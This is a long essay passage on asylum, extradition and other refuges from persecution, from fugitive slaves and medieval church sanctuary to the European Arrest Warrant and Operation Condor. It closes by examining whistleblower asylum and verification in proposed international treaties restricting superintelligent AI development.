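Even in Canada, a fugitive's safety could depend on a judge. John Anderson had killed a man who tried to capture him as he fled Missouri in 1853, and the United States requested his extradition for murder. In December 1860 a Toronto court ruled two to one that Canada could extradite him, because Missouri law had allowed the man he killed to seize him. Two months later, another court freed him because of a defect in the paperwork.

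### Asylum and arrest warrants in the European Union

Under the European Union's *Protocol (No 24) on Asylum for Nationals of Member States*, members treat one another as safe and normally may not consider an asylum claim from another member's citizen. Spain campaigned for this in the 1990s after Belgium had considered claims from two Basques whom Spain suspected of helping ETA, an armed separatist group. There are four exceptions. The first three apply if the claimant's own country suspends part of the European Convention on Human Rights in an emergency, if the EU has opened proceedings against that country for endangering the Union's basic values, or if the EU has found that the country endangered them. The fourth lets any member decide on its own to consider a claim, but that member must tell the other governments and presume that the claim is unfounded.

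EU citizens can usually live in another member state without asylum, so the protocol matters less to most of them than the European Arrest Warrant, which governments agreed on in 2002 to replace extradition within the Union. A judge in one country issues a warrant, and a judge in another must normally order the person's surrender within 60 days, without any minister's approval. For 32 categories of serious offence, the second judge does not check whether the act is also a crime in their own country (dual criminality). The system also drops the political offence exception, though the preamble allows a refusal if there are objective reasons to think the warrant is meant to punish someone for their opinions.

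The EU's Court of Justice added protections. In *Aranyosi* (2016), which concerned prisons in Hungary and Romania, it held that judges must postpone a surrender if the person faces a real risk of inhuman conditions, and may end the proceedings if nobody can rule that risk out. They must look first for general defects in the prisons and then for a danger to that person. In *LM* (2018), the court applied a similar test to unfair trials. An Irish judge had doubted whether Polish courts were still independent enough to try a suspected drug trafficker. The suspect could not show that the courts' problems would affect his case, and Ireland surrendered him. The test is demanding, since a government that controls its courts can interfere in any trial. But such a government has little reason to rig an ordinary drugs case, and an opposition politician could more easily explain why her case was at risk.

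Carles Puigdemont, the president of Catalonia, fled to Belgium in October 2017 after holding an independence referendum that Spain's courts had forbidden. Spain wanted to try him for rebellion and misusing public money. German police arrested him on 25 March 2018, when he crossed from Denmark, and a regional court released him on conditions while it considered Spain's warrant.

On 12 July 2018, judges at the Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberlandesgericht refused to surrender the Catalan leader Carles Puigdemont to Spain for rebellion, because the nearest German offence, high treason, required more force than anyone had used in Catalonia (*Matter Carles Puigdemont*, 2018). They agreed to surrender him for embezzlement, which fell into one of the 32 categories. They rejected his claim of political persecution because they thought it wrong to suspect an EU member of it. Under the rule of speciality,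 Spain could then have tried him only for embezzlement, and it withdrew the warrant a week later, as eucrim's *German Court Held Extradition of Catalan Leader Puigdemont Partly Inadmissable* explains. He went back to Belgium.

Puigdemont therefore escaped the more serious charge because the two criminal codes differed and rebellion was not on the list, without persuading anyone that Spain was persecuting him. Nine Catalan leaders who had stayed behind received sentences of 9 to 13 years in 2019, and the Spanish government pardoned them two years later. People in Spain still disagree about whether he was fleeing injustice or evading a legitimate prosecution.

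Belgian courts refused to surrender one of his ministers, Lluís Puig, on a different ground. They thought the Spanish Supreme Court had no clear legal authority to try him. Spanish judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether Belgium could refuse for this reason. In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-158/21* (2023), the court answered that Belgium could do so only in exceptional cases. Belgian judges would have to find both that the Supreme Court clearly lacked jurisdiction and that there were defects affecting the Spanish courts generally or an identifiable group of defendants. Spain could issue a new warrant after a refusal if doing so was proportionate.

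Spain eventually resolved the matter itself with an amnesty. According to Catalan News' *Spain lifts arrest warrants against Puigdemont and two former ministers* (2026), a judge withdrew the warrants on 6 October, minutes after the Constitutional Court ordered that the amnesty cover the remaining charges. The Supreme Court closed the case on 23 November. Catalan News' *Puigdemont to return to Catalonia on December 12* (2026) reports that he plans to fly to Barcelona and go straight to the regional parliament.

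Zbigniew Ziobro's case shows how much the protocol's fourth exception can depend on who governs the host country. Ziobro, a former Polish justice minister, and his deputy Marcin Romanowski fled to Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's government gave them asylum. Prosecutors accuse them of misusing a fund for crime victims, and both say the charges are political revenge. Orbán then lost an election, and Federalna's *Mađarska ukinula azil bivšem poljskom ministru pravde i njegovom zamjeniku* (2026) reports that Hungary had withdrawn their refugee status by July. Ziobro had already flown to the United States on the day the new government took office, and Poland has asked for his extradition, according to Týden's *Polsko požádalo Spojené státy o vydání obžalovaného exministra spravedlnosti* (2026). Polish officials suspect that Romanowski went to Serbia, where the European Arrest Warrant does not apply.

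### Operation Condor

In November 1975, intelligence officers from Argentina, Bolivia, Chile, Paraguay and Uruguay met in Santiago and agreed to hunt one another's exiles. Brazil joined the following year, and Peru and Ecuador in 1978, according to Review of Democracy's *The 50th anniversary of Operation Condor’s founding meeting in Chile* (2025). Third World Resurgence describes how the members kept a shared database in Santiago, sent messages through an encrypted channel and ran joint operations from a common office. Local security forces seized exiles or let foreign officers do it. The captors tortured many prisoners in secret jails, then killed them or flew them home without telling any court.

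Exiles in Argentina had already moved once or twice before the coup there in March 1976. Chile had sheltered left-wing Brazilians and Bolivians until its own military coup in 1973, after which many people fled to Argentina. Argentina still limited the Refugee Convention to events in Europe, so Latin American exiles mostly had to rely on recognition by UNHCR. In June 1976, thieves stole refugee records from a Catholic aid office in Buenos Aires, and within days armed men kidnapped about two dozen refugees from their hotels.

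In September 1976, security forces in Buenos Aires attacked the home of Mario Roger Julien and Victoria Grisonas, a Uruguayan couple, and both disappeared. Their two small children were found three months later in a public square in Valparaíso, Chile. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has since held Argentina responsible. Francesca Lessa, a scholar at the University of Oxford, gave expert evidence in the case.

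No official list of victims exists, because the operation was secret. Lessa has confirmed at least 805 victims between August 1969 and February 1981, using truth commission reports, trial records and declassified documents. The journalist John Dinges counted 654 in The Condor Years' *Transnational Repression*. Uruguayans were the largest group in his count, with 294 victims, and 469 of the arrests took place in Argentina. Both counts start before the Santiago meeting, when the same governments were already cooperating informally, so they cover cross-border repression in the region and not only Condor.

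Many exiles still found refuge in Mexico, Venezuela and western Europe. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay set up a special unit to kill exiles in Europe, but The Condor Years notes that many of the operations there failed. Distance did not always protect exiles. In September 1976, Chilean agents murdered the former foreign minister Orlando Letelier with a car bomb in Washington.

### Interpol notices and pursuit abroad

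The police of 196 countries exchange information through Interpol. At a member's request, Interpol can issue a *red notice*, which asks police everywhere to find a person and hold them for extradition. Members can also send a similar request, called a diffusion, directly to one another. Interpol does not arrest anyone itself, and each country decides what legal force to give these requests. Interpol's constitution forbids it to intervene in political matters, and its staff review the notices, but a government can disguise a political request by describing a critic as a fraudster. A person may learn of the notice only when border police detain them, possibly in a country much readier to return them than the one where they live.

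Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, recorded 126 incidents in 2025 in which governments went after people abroad, bringing the total since 2014 to 1,375 (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, *Collaboration and Resistance*, 2026). At least 54 governments have now done this, according to The Jakarta Post's *Transnational repression worsened last year* (2026), and China was responsible for the most incidents in 2025.

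These figures cover only direct physical incidents, such as killings, assaults, detentions and unlawful deportations, and not online threats or pressure on relatives at home. Freedom House thinks they probably include only a small fraction of even the physical incidents. They are therefore better evidence of the methods governments use than of how often they use them. The Daily Tribune's *Global Surge in ‘Transnational Repression’ Alarms Rights Group* reports 49 detentions and 48 unlawful deportations for 2025, together about three-quarters of the total. A foreign government can seldom have someone detained or deported without help from the host country's officials. More than half of the incidents took place in Southeast Asia and East Africa. Gorokhovskaia says that immigration restrictions elsewhere often keep exiles in these regions, close to the governments they fled.

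Eleven of the 2025 incidents involved Interpol notices or diffusions. Red Notice Monitor's *Reform on paper* names Egypt, Kuwait and Turkmenistan among the governments that used them. The law firm GYH (2026), which takes on such cases and so has a stake in the subject, calls the eleven a tiny share of the abuse and says that even Interpol doesn't know the total. Without it, nobody can tell whether Interpol's recent reforms have worked.

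### Courts, crowds and outside refuges

| Arrangement | What the host gave up | Who could stop a return | Refuge outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1850–61 | The right to shelter people escaping slavery | A federal commissioner, or sometimes a crowd | Canada |
| European Union since 2004 | Most grounds for refusing to surrender a suspect | Judges, in exceptional cases | Non-EU countries, subject to their own treaties |
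| Operation Condor, 1975–78 | Nothing openly; its security services helped the pursuers | Nobody, in most cases | Mexico, Venezuela and western Europe |

Argentina had promised far less in law about returning fugitives than Ohio or Germany, yet it was the most dangerous of the three for an exile. So a formal right to refuse is a poor guide to safety if the police or army can ignore it. A fugitive also needs someone independent who hears the case before the return and can stop it. German judges could do this for Puigdemont. A commissioner in Boston could too, but the 1850 Act had already made slavery a sufficient reason to return someone, so he had little to decide beyond whether he had the right person.

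Outside refuges mattered most where these checks failed. The 1850 Act made Philadelphia less safe for fugitives but had no force in Toronto, and Condor's members had no say over whom Sweden or Mexico admitted. The EU's system has not faced a comparable test. It works tolerably because most members' courts deserve most of the trust that the rules require. If several governments took control of their courts at once, each might accept the others' warrants, and a dissident would be safer outside the Union.

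### Suspects in ordinary crimes

Most people who flee across a border to avoid trial are not dissidents, and their victims have a claim to justice. British police arrested Rachid Ramda in 1995 on suspicion of financing bombings on the Paris underground railway that killed eight people, but Britain did not extradite him to France until December 2005. Hussain Osman fled to Rome after trying to bomb the London Underground in July 2005, and Italy returned him to Britain under a European Arrest Warrant within two months of the attack. Both men are now serving long sentences.

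Part of the delay in Ramda's case was justified. In 2002 English judges blocked his extradition because the minister had not properly considered a claim that French police had beaten a key witness. A faster system might have skipped that question, but answering it should have taken far less than ten years. Judges can decide within weeks and still refuse extradition when the evidence of danger is strong, as the *Aranyosi* ruling requires.

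Refuge can also protect persecutors. Jorge Tróccoli, a Uruguayan naval intelligence officer during the dictatorship, moved to Italy in 2007 as prosecutors at home prepared to charge him. Uruguay asked for his extradition, but its embassy delivered the documents too late and Italy released him. He stayed free until 2021, when Italy's highest court upheld a life sentence for his part in the murders of exiles under Operation Condor.

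## Protection without leaving the ruler's jurisdiction

Some people who could not leave their own country have found safety in churches, embassies or camps guarded by foreign soldiers, and courts have protected many more. One hypothesis is that each of these substitutes for asylum worked only while a second power could refuse the ruler's demands.

### Church sanctuary in medieval England

Until 1624, English law let a suspected criminal take refuge in a church. *The English Law of Sanctuary*, by the legal historian Baker, explains that he could use any church or consecrated cemetery, and that if a church had no consecrated ground outside it, he only had to grasp the door handle or knocker. He was then safe for forty days, whether he was a debtor, a murderer or a traitor.

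After forty days the authorities still could not drag the fugitive out of the church, but anyone who fed him became an accessory to his crime. He could surrender, or run to another church and claim forty more days. If he had committed a felony, he could also *abjure the realm*, which meant swearing to leave England for ever. A coroner came to the church, recorded his confession before witnesses and named a port. Officials seized everything he owned except his shirt, breeches and a coat or gown. He walked to the port carrying a wooden cross as his passport, and a series of constables escorted him. If he left the road or came back without the king's permission, a court could sentence him to death without a trial, since he had already confessed. The law treated him as dead from the moment he took the oath, so his wife could remarry. Baker doubts that the system worked well, because many men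 must have slipped away from their escorts.

Ordinary sanctuary therefore gave a fugitive time to get out of England, and other countries provided protection after that. Some religious houses, among them Westminster and Durham, offered something closer to asylum, where fugitives could stay for life and work at a trade. But according to Legal History Miscellany's *Murder in Sanctuary* (2021), these houses claimed the privilege as part of jurisdictional rights that the crown had granted them.

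Historians explain the king's restraint in different ways. *Sanctuary*, an article comparing the medieval practice with modern American versions, says that kings and parliaments deferred to the Church's authority. The On-line Reference Book for Medieval Studies describes abjuration as a compromise between rulers who needed to punish criminals and a Church that had to defend its holy ground. Baker gives the Church less credit, noting that it could excommunicate violators but never had the physical power to keep the king's men out, and that the king's own judges decided which places counted as sanctuaries. These accounts are compatible if a king could always break sanctuary but faced serious consequences for doing so.

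In June 1483 the widowed queen Elizabeth Woodville was in sanctuary at Westminster with her nine-year-old son. The boy's uncle, Richard, Duke of Gloucester, wanted custody of him. Armed men surrounded the sanctuary, and the Archbishop of Canterbury persuaded Elizabeth to hand the boy over. Gloucester took the throne within weeks, and the boy and his elder brother disappeared in the Tower of London.

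Three years later another king's men took Humphrey Stafford, a rebel, from an abbey near Abingdon. The abbot produced a forged charter in the name of an Anglo-Saxon king. The judges ruled against Stafford, and he was hanged. They said that a permanent sanctuary needed royal and papal grants from before 1189, which few places could produce.

Parliament abolished the rest of sanctuary in stages. In 1531 it stopped felons from going into exile, because able-bodied men might be joining foreign armies and navies, and made them live in an English sanctuary instead. In 1534, the year it recognised Henry VIII as head of the English Church, it ended sanctuary for treason, the charge a king's enemies had most reason to fear. Henry then closed the monasteries, and with them most of the great sanctuaries. A law of 1540 ended sanctuary for murder, rape, burglary, robbery and arson. Parliament abolished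 what was left in 1624, and Baker finds no sign that the Church protested.

This sequence fits the hypothesis, but the crown's control of the Church was not the only cause. Some sanctuary men used the churches as a base for robbery, and people had complained about this for generations. Catholic countries were restricting sanctuary too. The break with Rome probably does more to explain why reform met so little resistance than why people wanted it.

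### Relocation inside one country

At the end of 2025, 82.2 million people were displaced inside their own countries, according to the Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre's *Global Report on Internal Displacement 2026*. Conflict and violence had displaced 68.6 million of them, and disasters 13.6 million. The total fell for the first time in a decade, but nearly three-quarters of the countries with people displaced by conflict had no up-to-date figures, so part of the fall may be an artefact of outdated data.

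In 1998 Francis Deng, a Sudanese diplomat working for the UN, presented thirty Guiding Principles on Internal Displacement. Under them, displaced people may look for safety elsewhere in their country or seek asylum abroad, and nobody may force them back to a place where their life, safety, liberty or health would be at risk. This is close to non-refoulement within a single state. But the principles are not a treaty, and they assign the main duty of protection to the national authorities.

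African governments went further in the Kampala Convention, adopted in 2009 and in force since 2012. It makes similar duties binding on the more than thirty states that have joined. *When the Numbers Fall, Don’t Look Away*, a commentary from the Jordanian organisation ARDD, overlooks this treaty when it says that displaced people have no binding framework. But it correctly says that they remain under "the very state that may be targeting them".

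The Kampala Convention does provide for that case on paper, since it repeats the African Union's right to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. The Union has never used this right against a government's will. In December 2015 its security council approved a force of 5,000 troops for Burundi, where the government was killing opponents. Burundi refused to admit them, and African leaders dropped the plan the following month.

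Refugee law has its own test of whether moving within a country is good enough. Hathaway noted in *The Michigan Guidelines on the Internal Protection Alternative* (1999) that governments were increasingly using it to turn down asylum seekers. UNHCR's *Guidelines on International Protection* (2003) tell officials to name a particular place, then consider whether the applicant could reach it safely and lawfully, be out of danger there, and lead a relatively normal life without undue hardship. Officials should not expect her to hide her politics or religion to stay safe.

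Suppose a woman is fleeing a militia in the north of her country. If the militia cannot reach her in the capital and the police there would protect her, she may not need asylum abroad. If she is fleeing the government, UNHCR presumes that she would not be safe anywhere in the country, because national authorities act everywhere in it. The same presumption normally applies if she is fleeing a provincial governor, whose authority comes from the state. Only clear evidence can rebut it, for example evidence that the state has lost control of part of its territory.

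These are guidelines, and courts in different countries apply them differently, but they reflect the judgement of an agency with decades of experience of such cases. They support the hypothesis because UNHCR expects relocation to protect people from persecutors weaker than the state, and from the state itself only where its power does not reach.

Distance from the persecutor may also be temporary. The Zamzam camp in Darfur sheltered hundreds of thousands of displaced Sudanese until the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces overran it in April 2025. The UN human rights office counted more than 1,000 civilians killed in three days.

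### Srebrenica and the UN bases in South Sudan

UNHCR also warns officials not to assume that someone is safe because an international organisation controls the area. It says international organisations "do not have the attributes of a State".

In April 1993 the UN Security Council declared the Bosnian town of Srebrenica a "safe area". Bosnian Serb forces were besieging it, and tens of thousands of Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims) were trapped inside. The council soon gave five other places the same status. The UN Secretary-General advised that deterring attacks on the six areas would take about 34,000 more troops, but the council approved only about 7,600.

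In July 1995 a few hundred lightly armed Dutch soldiers were guarding Srebrenica. NATO aircraft made one small attack on the advancing Serbs on 11 July and then stopped, after the Serbs threatened to kill Dutch hostages. The town fell that day. More than 20,000 people fled to the Dutch base, and the soldiers let about 5,000 of them inside. Two days later the soldiers made those people leave, although Serb troops were separating the men from the women outside. Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys from the enclave.

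In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands partly liable for the deaths of about 350 men who had been inside the base. The judges estimated that the men would have had only a 10 per cent chance of escaping the Serbs if the soldiers had let them stay. The UN had the right to refuse the Serbs entry, but its soldiers at Srebrenica had almost no means to enforce this. Another safe area, Goražde, survived. After Srebrenica fell, Western governments threatened heavy bombing if the Serbs attacked Goražde, though it also had a stronger Bosnian garrison.

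The UN did better in South Sudan. When civil war broke out in December 2013, government soldiers in the capital, Juba, murdered civilians from the Nuer ethnic group. Thousands of people fled to UN bases, and the peacekeepers opened the gates. At their peak, these "protection of civilians" sites held more than 200,000 people. Many of them were hiding from their own country's army, which mostly stayed outside the sites. In January 2014 peacekeepers at Bor refused to let a minister's armed guards into the base. President Salva Kiir accused the UN of behaving like a parallel government.

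The sites were far from safe. An armed crowd broke into the Bor site in April 2014 and killed at least 47 people. In February 2016 gunmen, some in army uniform, attacked the site at Malakal, killed at least 30 people and burned much of it. Soldiers raped women who left the sites for food or firewood. Even so, the number killed inside was small compared with the number sheltered, and many of those sheltered would probably have died without the bases.

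The peacekeepers in South Sudan had guns and a fence, but they were there with the government's consent. President Kiir could have told them to leave, though this would have meant a quarrel with the governments that were feeding much of his population. Mali's military rulers told a UN force of more than 10,000 to leave in June 2023, and it left within about six months.

### Embassies

An embassy can shelter only a few people, but hardly any government will force its way into one. During Haya de la Torre's five years in the Colombian embassy in Lima, Peruvian police and soldiers stood guard around it.

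In 1950 the International Court of Justice ruled that the regional treaty allowed embassy asylum only in urgent cases. He had requested asylum three months after the rebellion, and the judges did not think that ordinary prosecution was the kind of danger the treaty meant. They made an exception for governments that used their courts as a cover for arbitrary action, but did not find that Peru was doing so. They also held that Peru did not have to let him leave the country. In 1951 they added that Colombia should end the asylum without surrendering him, but declined to say how. He stayed in the embassy until the two governments eventually negotiated his departure for Mexico.

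UNHCR's handbook lists a Latin American treaty on diplomatic asylum signed at Caracas in 1954, the year he left. The treaty gave the sheltering state the right to decide whether an offence was political, a right Colombia had claimed, and required the local government to let the fugitive leave. Few countries outside Latin America accept such a rule.

Peru's soldiers could have taken the building in minutes, but they held back because diplomatic premises are inviolable. Governments keep this rule partly to protect their own embassies. Ecuador broke it in April 2024, when police climbed into the Mexican embassy in Quito and seized Jorge Glas, a former vice-president to whom Mexico had just granted asylum. Ecuador said he was a convicted criminal abusing the privilege. Mexico cut off diplomatic relations, but Glas went to prison.

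The sheltering government can also end its protection. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, spent almost seven years in Ecuador's embassy in London. In 2019, under a new president, Ecuador withdrew his asylum and invited the British police in.

### A blacklist that covers the world

Abousfian Abdelrazik spent fourteen months in the Canadian embassy in Sudan. Years before that, Sudan had jailed him as an opponent of Omar al-Bashir's government. He fled to Canada, which accepted him as a refugee in 1992 and made him a citizen in 1995. In 2003 he went back to visit his sick mother. Sudanese officials detained him twice, for about twenty months in total, and he says they beat him with a rubber hose. They never charged him. In 2005 Sudan's justice ministry cleared him of links to al-Qaeda.

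On 31 July 2006 the UN Security Council put Abdelrazik on its terrorism list, which it had created in 1999 for the Taliban and later extended to people associated with al-Qaeda anywhere. A committee with the same members as the council decides who is listed. According to Canada's Federal Court (2009), every state had to freeze a listed person's assets and stop him from entering or crossing its territory. The committee needed no criminal conviction, gave Abdelrazik no hearing and could keep him on the list without giving reasons, as it did when it rejected his first request for removal in December 2007.

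The travel ban let a state admit its own nationals, but it could admit others only for a court case or with the committee's approval. A dual citizen like Abdelrazik could therefore still go to Canada. A refugee with only one nationality would have been worse off, because the one country free to admit him was the country he was fleeing.

Abdelrazik moved into the Canadian embassy in Khartoum in April 2008 because he feared another arrest. Canada fed him there after the committee cleared it to spend up to $400 a month on him. Officials repeatedly promised him an emergency passport if he could show a paid ticket home. He produced one, but the foreign minister refused the passport on 3 April 2009, about two hours before the flight.

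In court the government blamed the UN list. Justice Russell Zinn found that Canada itself had violated Abdelrazik's constitutional right to enter the country and ordered the government to bring him back. Zinn saw no evidence linking Abdelrazik to terrorism beyond his acquaintance with two men. He wrote that "the accuser is also the judge" because a state that asked for a person to be listed could also sit on the committee that heard that person's appeal. Ministers gave way (Centre for Constitutional Studies, *Abdelrazik set to return to Canada as government retreats from confrontation*, 2009), and Abdelrazik flew home that June.

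Abdelrazik was still on the list, so it was a crime to pay him a salary until the committee removed him in late 2011 (Taipei Times, 2011). He sued the Canadian government for complicity in his detention and torture. According to the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group's *Letter of Support for Abousfian Abdelrazik* (2026), the government has admitted that its intelligence service gave Sudanese interrogators questions to ask him. By June 2026 the trial had ended, but the court had not given judgment.

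European judges had ruled in a case about the same list a year before Zinn. In October 2001 the EU froze the assets that Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, held there, because the UN had listed him. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice held that it could not review the Security Council's decision but could review the European law that carried it out. It annulled that law as it applied to Kadi, because nobody had told him the evidence against him or given him a chance to answer it. The Commission gave him a short summary of reasons and kept the freeze. He won again in 2010, but an appeal kept his money frozen until the UN delisted him in 2012.

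Kadi's victories in court did not free his money, but they helped change the UN's procedure, because the list would stop working across much of the rich world if European courts refused to enforce it. In December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent reviewer of requests for removal from the list. Since 2011 the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless every committee member disagrees or the council decides otherwise.

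By September 2024 the committee had granted 71 of the 102 removal requests that went through the full process (United Nations, 2024). It had granted 65 of the first 88 (United Nations, 2021), but only 6 of the next 14. The early cases may have included more people who should never have been listed, and 14 cases are too few to show that the review has become harsher.

The Ombudsperson's independence has limits. One government said it would stop him from meeting a petitioner in person, so he had to interview the man by video. In remarks published by the United Nations (2023), the Ombudsperson pointed out that the office has no managerial authority over its support staff. People on the UN's other sanctions lists must instead use a "Focal Point", which United Nations documents describe as receiving and processing requests. The Ombudsperson's office will exist only until June 2027 unless the Security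 Council renews it, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*.

### Independent courts and federations

Zinn's ruling counts against the hypothesis. A Canadian judge who commanded no soldiers ordered the Canadian government to do something it had refused to do, and it obeyed. Independent courts regularly protect people in this way, and they protect far more people than asylum does. For example, someone whom the Canadian police detain unlawfully needs a lawyer and has no reason to flee the country.

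Cases like this refute the hypothesis if the "second power" has to be another state. If it can be anyone able to refuse the ruler, the hypothesis is true almost by definition, since something must have stopped the ruler. A more useful version is that protection lasts as long as the ruler cannot easily remove or ignore whoever is refusing. Canadian ministers could not have defied Zinn without a political crisis, whereas the Security Council could close the Ombudsperson's office by letting its mandate expire.

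Judges often have less power than Zinn used. The Canadian government has spent more than twenty years trying to deport Mohamed Harkat, an Algerian whom it accuses of links to terrorism. In June 2026 a judge found a decision against him unreasonable but sent the question back for another official to decide (Bronskill, *Mohamed Harkat, facing deportation, wins round in bid to stay in Canada*, 2026). Independent judges may also agree with the government. In 1944 the US Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the wartime order that excluded people of Japanese descent from the West Coast. The army had removed about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens.

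A German trial shows what happens when a ruler no longer fears the courts. In December 1933 judges in Leipzig acquitted four of the five men accused of setting fire to the German parliament. Three of the four were Bulgarian communists, including Georgi Dimitrov. The Nazi government kept them in custody anyway. In February 1934 the Soviet Union gave the three Bulgarians citizenship, and Germany let them fly to Moscow. The fourth man, the German communist Ernst Torgler, had no other state to claim him and stayed in custody until 1935. Hitler set up a new court for treason cases within months of the verdict. (Moscow was a poor refuge in the end for one of the Bulgarians, Blagoi Popov, who spent years in Soviet labour camps.)

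A federation divides power by territory, which makes it more like a world of several states. It protects people best from local persecutors. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used soldiers to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock, and President Eisenhower sent the army to escort them in. Protecting someone from the central government is harder. American states may refuse to help federal officers arrest immigrants, much as northern states refused to help catch fugitive slaves, but they cannot lawfully stop the officers from making the arrests.

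A member state can sometimes offer more protection when the central government is weak. After a failed coup in Berlin in 1920, one of its leaders, Hermann Ehrhardt, lived in Munich under the protection of Bavaria's police chief, although the national government wanted him arrested. Bavaria had its own police and a sympathetic local army command, and the national government did not want to fight them. The refuge protected people who did not deserve it, as members of Ehrhardt's secret organisation went on to murder two prominent politicians.

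Prussia had three-fifths of Germany's population and about 90,000 police, which should have made it a much stronger check than Bavaria. In July 1932 the chancellor, Franz von Papen, dismissed Prussia's elected government by emergency decree. Its ministers chose to go to court rather than resist by force. In October the judges ruled partly in their favour but left Papen in control of the police force. When Hitler became chancellor three months later, he gave control of it to Hermann Göring.

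## Could refuge survive a single authority over dangerous AI?

Some researchers think that governments should forbid the most dangerous AI development everywhere, under an authority that no country can ignore. Such an authority could have much narrower powers than a world state. But it would have to find people in every country who were doing forbidden work, and it might sometimes accuse the wrong people.

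The case for worldwide control starts from the danger of *artificial superintelligence*, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, and that building it too soon could lead to human extinction. They note that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. A disaster would reach everyone, whichever country caused it, so a ban would protect people only if it covered every capable country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

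Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, also argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments have little time, because the spread of AI chips, better algorithms or the release of a dangerous model could make restraint impossible, possibly without anyone noticing.

### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. In November 2025 they published a complete treaty in fifteen articles, with commentary. They accept that no government is ready to sign it.

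A coalition led by the United States and China would ban the training of any AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for some leading models in 2025. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a declared and monitored building. People could keep using existing AI systems.

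Limits on computing would not work for long by themselves, because better algorithms have been cutting the operations needed for a given result to about a third of the previous year's number. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer, and forbids states to fund, teach or publish it. Each state would set its own penalties. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work in the banned fields, and the coalition could monitor where those people now work. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that governments could track many of the most important ones.

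States outside the coalition could not buy AI chips from its members. Given credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the coalition, was trying to build superintelligence, a member could respond with sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort with sabotage or a military attack on the hardware. The draft rules out regime change and annexation, as does *Article XII* of a parallel treaty text on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about superintelligence.

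An Executive Council would govern the coalition. At first it would have two members, the United States and China, and it could act only when both agreed.

### Asylum for informants

Article X of the draft requires members to offer "asylum or humanitarian protection" to whistleblowers and their families. The clause covers anyone who, in good faith, gives credible information about a violation of the agreement or about other activities that seriously risk human extinction. Members must also provide safe-conduct documents and coordinate secure transit. They may not retaliate by imprisoning whistleblowers, cancelling their visas or restricting their movement.

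The clause would give the people it covers more than refugee law does. Governments have declined since 1948 to accept a general duty to grant asylum, and the clause would impose such a duty, though only for a very small group. An informant would not have to cross a border first, since safe-conduct and transit are most useful to someone still inside the country. (Colombia asked Peru for a safe-conduct in 1949.) But the duty falls on all the members together, and the draft does not specify which member must take a particular person.

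Scher and colleagues cite two American laws as precedents. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. They also think governments may need to amend or supplement the Refugee Convention so that persecution for AI whistleblowing qualifies someone as a refugee. It would often qualify already, because a government that jails someone for exposing its secret project will probably treat her as a political opponent.

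The clause requires several governments, so that an informant can flee the one that is cheating and be taken in by another that wants her information. Her host is more willing than most refugees' hosts, but her refuge depends on her being useful to the enforcers. Samuel von Pufendorf's version of asylum had the same limitation, because states could reserve it for strangers who had something to offer.

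The draft offers much less to people whom the enforcers themselves persecute. Suppose an official reveals that her government uses its list of AI researchers to harass critics. The clause protects her only if the harassment violates the agreement. She could argue that it does, because the draft requires penalties to be proportionate, but her disclosure is far from the reports of hidden data centres that the clause was written to protect. Even an informant whom the clause plainly covers could go unprotected, because complaints about mistreatment go to the Executive Council, where the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

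None of the draft's fifteen articles deals with extradition, so a member state would keep its ordinary right to refuse to hand someone over. That right would protect far more people than the asylum clause, but the draft does not state it, and a later amendment could remove it.

### Asylum in the verification papers

Several papers on how to check that governments keep to an AI agreement also recommend asylum as a way to get information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) pairs asylum guarantees with reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues list asylum or refugee status alongside financial rewards, training and a workplace culture that favours reporting. They are unsure whether any of these would work against a government that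 chose loyal staff and told each of them very little.

Baker and colleagues pay more attention than the others to how an informant would make contact. A government might film its researchers, tamper with their computers, and block or alter their messages, in which case ordinary tools for private communication would not help. They propose that foreign verifiers physically secure a building near the workplace. The government would have to send relevant employees there from time to time, and the visits could all be the same length so that nobody could pick out the informant. The building would work a little like an embassy, except that the employee would go back to work afterwards. An informant could pass on information there, but she would still need a way to escape.

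Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned research, and proposes asylum guarantees that extend to a whistleblower's family. Including the family is sensible, because a government can punish an exile through relatives who stayed behind. Many of the other methods, including lie detectors, sting operations and monitoring software on work computers, would give governments more power over researchers. Scher expects that penalties could include prison, and warns that without adequate safeguards these methods could serve "political repression". Baker and colleagues also worry that verification could centralise information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

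The papers also differ on who may search. In the draft agreement, both members of the Executive Council must approve an inspection of a suspected site. *Article X* from If Anyone Builds It has the same asylum clause, but an international agency carries out the inspections and a majority of its council can approve them. Scher goes further and suggests international search warrants for homes, files and computers, perhaps approved by an international judge whose appointment the host country has accepted.

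### Three designs

How refuge would fare under worldwide control over AI depends on the form that control takes. A *narrow treaty*, like the draft agreement, leaves arrests to independent states. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states are not secretly building nuclear weapons, already works within such limits. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the agency can inspect sites and report violations to the UN Security Council, but cannot take action itself.

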